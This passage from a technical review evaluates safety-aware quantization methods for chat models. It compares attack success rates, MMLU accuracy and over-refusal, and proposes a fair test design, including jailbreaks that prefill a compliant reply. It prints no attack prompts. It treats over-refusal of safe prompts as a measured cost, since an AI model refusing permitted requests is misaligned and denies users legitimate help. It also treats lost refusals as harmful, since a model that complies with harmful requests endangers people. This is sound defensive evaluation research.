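The result on Llama-2-7B looks weaker still when broken down by category. On offensiveness, the original scored 48.2%, the OSTQuant build 51.1% and the contrastive build 58.6%. Across the other six categories, their unweighted averages were 50.6%, 48.4% and 48.1%. The contrastive build's advantage over the OSTQuant build therefore comes entirely from offensiveness, where it scored 10 points higher than the model it was meant to preserve.

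A high offensiveness score doesn't show that Llama-2-7B has kept its safety training. The GPTQ build has a perplexity of 3,251 and can't write usable text, yet its offensiveness score of 52.5% is also better than the original model's. On the questions where OSTQuant did worse than the original, the contrastive loss recovered none of the difference on average.

### Q-realign and Q-resafe on other models

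Q-realign's gains are much larger than its sampling error on all three models tested. The table shows results, in percentages, after fine-tuning on Alpaca data with 10% harmful examples. Q-realign's builds use W8A8, and accuracy is again measured on MMLU.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 67.1 | 44.2 | 60.4 |
| ASR, best other defence | 9.8 (PTST) | 15.0 (PTST) | 11.7 (Lisa) |
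| ASR, Q-realign | 4.0 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| Accuracy, no defence | 68.8 | 48.3 | 74.3 |
| Accuracy, Q-realign | 66.5 | 47.8 | 72.8 |

Fine-tuning did more damage to Gemma and Qwen than to Llama, and Q-realign left them with a lower ASR. It also reduced their accuracy more, by 2.3 points for Gemma and 1.5 for Qwen. The gaps of about 6 points between Q-realign and the best other defence are more than three standard errors, given AdvBench's 520 requests.

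Q-realign also worked on models fine-tuned for narrower tasks. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST-2, a film review sentiment dataset, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Q-realign cut the ASR from 56.5% to 12.7% on the first and from 21.5% to 3.5% on the second. Accuracy fell by about a point on SST-2 and 0.7 points on GSM8K.

This is the broadest evidence for any of the four methods, though all of it concerns refusals lost to fine-tuning.

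Q-resafe avoided more than 95% of the rise in ASR on both models tested, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The original Gemma-7B had an ASR of 9.2%. After quantization with QLoRA on ordinary UltraChat conversations, its 4-bit build had an ASR of 39.1%, compared with 10.1% with Q-resafe. Q-resafe also lowered the ASR of builds in two common 4-bit formats, from 23.9% to 5.5% in NF4 and from 35.2% to 6.0% in FP4, a floating-point format.

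Critical Weight Protection has less consistent support. Al Hakim and colleagues varied both the share of protected weights and β, which sets how much the score discounts weights needed for general ability. Across the nine combinations, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR on Do-Not-Answer ranged from 4.3% to 5.6%, compared with 6.0% under plain AWQ. An ASR of 6% measured on 939 requests has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so most of those differences could be chance, and the results give no reason to prefer one setting. The gains on MultiJail are larger and clearly exceed the sampling error in all three languages on Llama-3.1-8B, and in Korean and Arabic on Qwen2.5-7B.

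### Larger models and other kinds of model

None of the four methods has a reported result on a model above 13 billion weights. Wee and colleagues cite limited GPU memory as the reason they didn't test larger models. Tan and colleagues report that Q-realign could handle 30 billion weights on a single RTX 4090, so memory alone doesn't explain why their tests stop at 9 billion.

Results on small models may overstate how much safety-aware quantization would help larger ones. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, Kharinaev and colleagues found that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods. The flat refusal rate of Qwen3.6-27B is consistent with this. If large models lose few refusals at 4 bits, a safety term has fewer to recover but could still increase over-refusal.

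All the models in the four papers are also dense chat models, in which every weight is used to compute every token. Other designs could break assumptions the methods rely on.

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If a rounding error changes the router's choice, different weights process the token, and a refusal margin could change abruptly rather than in proportion to the error. Calibration could also miss experts that the calibration text rarely activates, and some of these might matter for harmful requests.

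A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, so the decision to refuse may come hundreds of tokens into the output. Small quantization errors have more time to build up, and a loss that protects the start of a reply would protect the start of the reasoning instead. An agent that uses tools can do harm by sending an email or running a command while its text looks harmless, so an evaluator has to check its actions as well as its text.

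MXFP4 and NVFP4 are newer 4-bit floating-point formats in which small blocks of numbers share a scale. Neither appears in the four papers' experiments, and Q-resafe's FP4 test used an older format from the bitsandbytes library. Kaya's MXFP4 builds shifted compliance by different amounts than the default 4-bit builds did, so a result in one 4-bit format may not hold in another.

### A fair test

A fair test would isolate the effect of the safety term from everything else that differs between an original and its quantized copy. That takes more builds than any of the four papers compares:

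| Build | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 16-bit original | Sets the refusal and over-refusal rates to preserve |
| Ordinary 8-bit build | Shows how much the rates change when rounding is mild |
| Ordinary 4-bit build | Shows how many refusals rounding removes |
| 4-bit build, safety term off | Shows the effect of the method's data and optimization |
| 4-bit build, safety term on | Shows the effect of the safety term |
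| 16-bit model with the same safety training | Shows how much the training helps without quantization |

For contrastive quantization, switching the term off only requires setting a to zero. For Q-realign, the control would use the harmless inputs' reconstruction loss for the harmful inputs too. For Critical Weight Protection, it would protect the same number of weights, chosen at random. Q-resafe has no single term to remove, so a reasonable control would be plain distillation from the original model on the same prompts. The last row of the table applies only to methods that train the weights.

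All the 4-bit builds should use the same amount of memory. If a method keeps some weights at 16 bits, the ordinary build should get the same extra memory, for instance through smaller quantization groups. A model that averages 11.2 bits per weight should have to beat an 8-bit build.

#### Repeated builds

Comparing one build of each kind isn't enough, because the exact pattern of rounding can shift refusal by itself. Across Kaya's three shuffled versions of Llama-3.2-3B, the change in compliance had a standard deviation of about 3 points. If ordinary builds vary as much, the difference between the averages for two kinds, with five builds of each, would still have a standard error of about 2 points. A researcher could vary the builds by drawing a new calibration sample for each one.

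#### Choice of models

The test should include at least one model that clearly loses refusals at 4 bits. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 68 points, would be a good candidate once someone has confirmed that rounding caused the loss. The test should also include a model that refuses more after quantization, as Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B did. A method that makes the quantized model match the original should lower refusal on that model, while a method that only strengthens refusal would push it further from the original. Testing only models that have lost refusals would not separate these methods, because both should raise refusal there.

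#### Prompts and labels

Every build should answer the same prompts so that the researcher can use the paired analysis. If 10% of labels change between two builds, the 95% margin of error on the shift is about 2.8 points with 500 prompts and 1.4 points with 2,000.

Measuring over-refusal requires an equally large prompt set. Abbas and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization changed the refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts by up to 3.6 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. A safety-aware method could therefore add 3 points of over-refusal and look no different from ordinary 8-bit quantization on that set. Their eight original models refused between 2.0% and 45.6% of the safe prompts, so the test should measure the change for each model separately.

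The same judge should assess replies to harmful and harmless requests. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) does this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which checks whether quantized models follow benign instructions and whether they improperly comply with harmful or deceptive ones. The fair test would add a label for incoherent replies, and people would check a sample of replies from every build without knowing which build produced them.

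The test prompts must come from sources the method hasn't used. AdvBench is a poor choice for two of the four methods, because Critical Weight Protection computes its scores on AdvBench and Q-resafe used AdvBench requests in some experiments. Memorisation during the original training is a smaller worry. Abbas and colleagues found no evidence that memorised AdvBench items drive refusal or the change in refusal at 4 bits, but they checked only ordinary quantization, so their result can't rule out overfitting by a safety-aware method.

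The jailbreaks should also be of types absent from the calibration data, and some should supply the start of a compliant reply. At least two of the test languages should be absent from the method's safety data. Models often write less coherently in such languages, so the separate label for incoherent replies matters most there.

#### Reading the result

The researcher should fix the acceptable fall in refusal and the acceptable rise in over-refusal before running the test. Suppose both limits are 2 points and the averages come out as follows:

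| Build | Refusal of harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 15% |
| Ordinary 8-bit | 90% | 15% |
| Ordinary 4-bit | 82% | 12% |
| 4-bit, safety term off | 84% | 13% |
| 4-bit, safety term on | 89% | 19% |

The safety-aware build recovers 7 of the 8 lost points, but 2 of those also return with the safety term off, so the term adds 5. The build meets the limit on refusal but not the limit on over-refusal, because its over-refusal rate is 4 points above the original model's. It would count as a success by the measures in the four papers.
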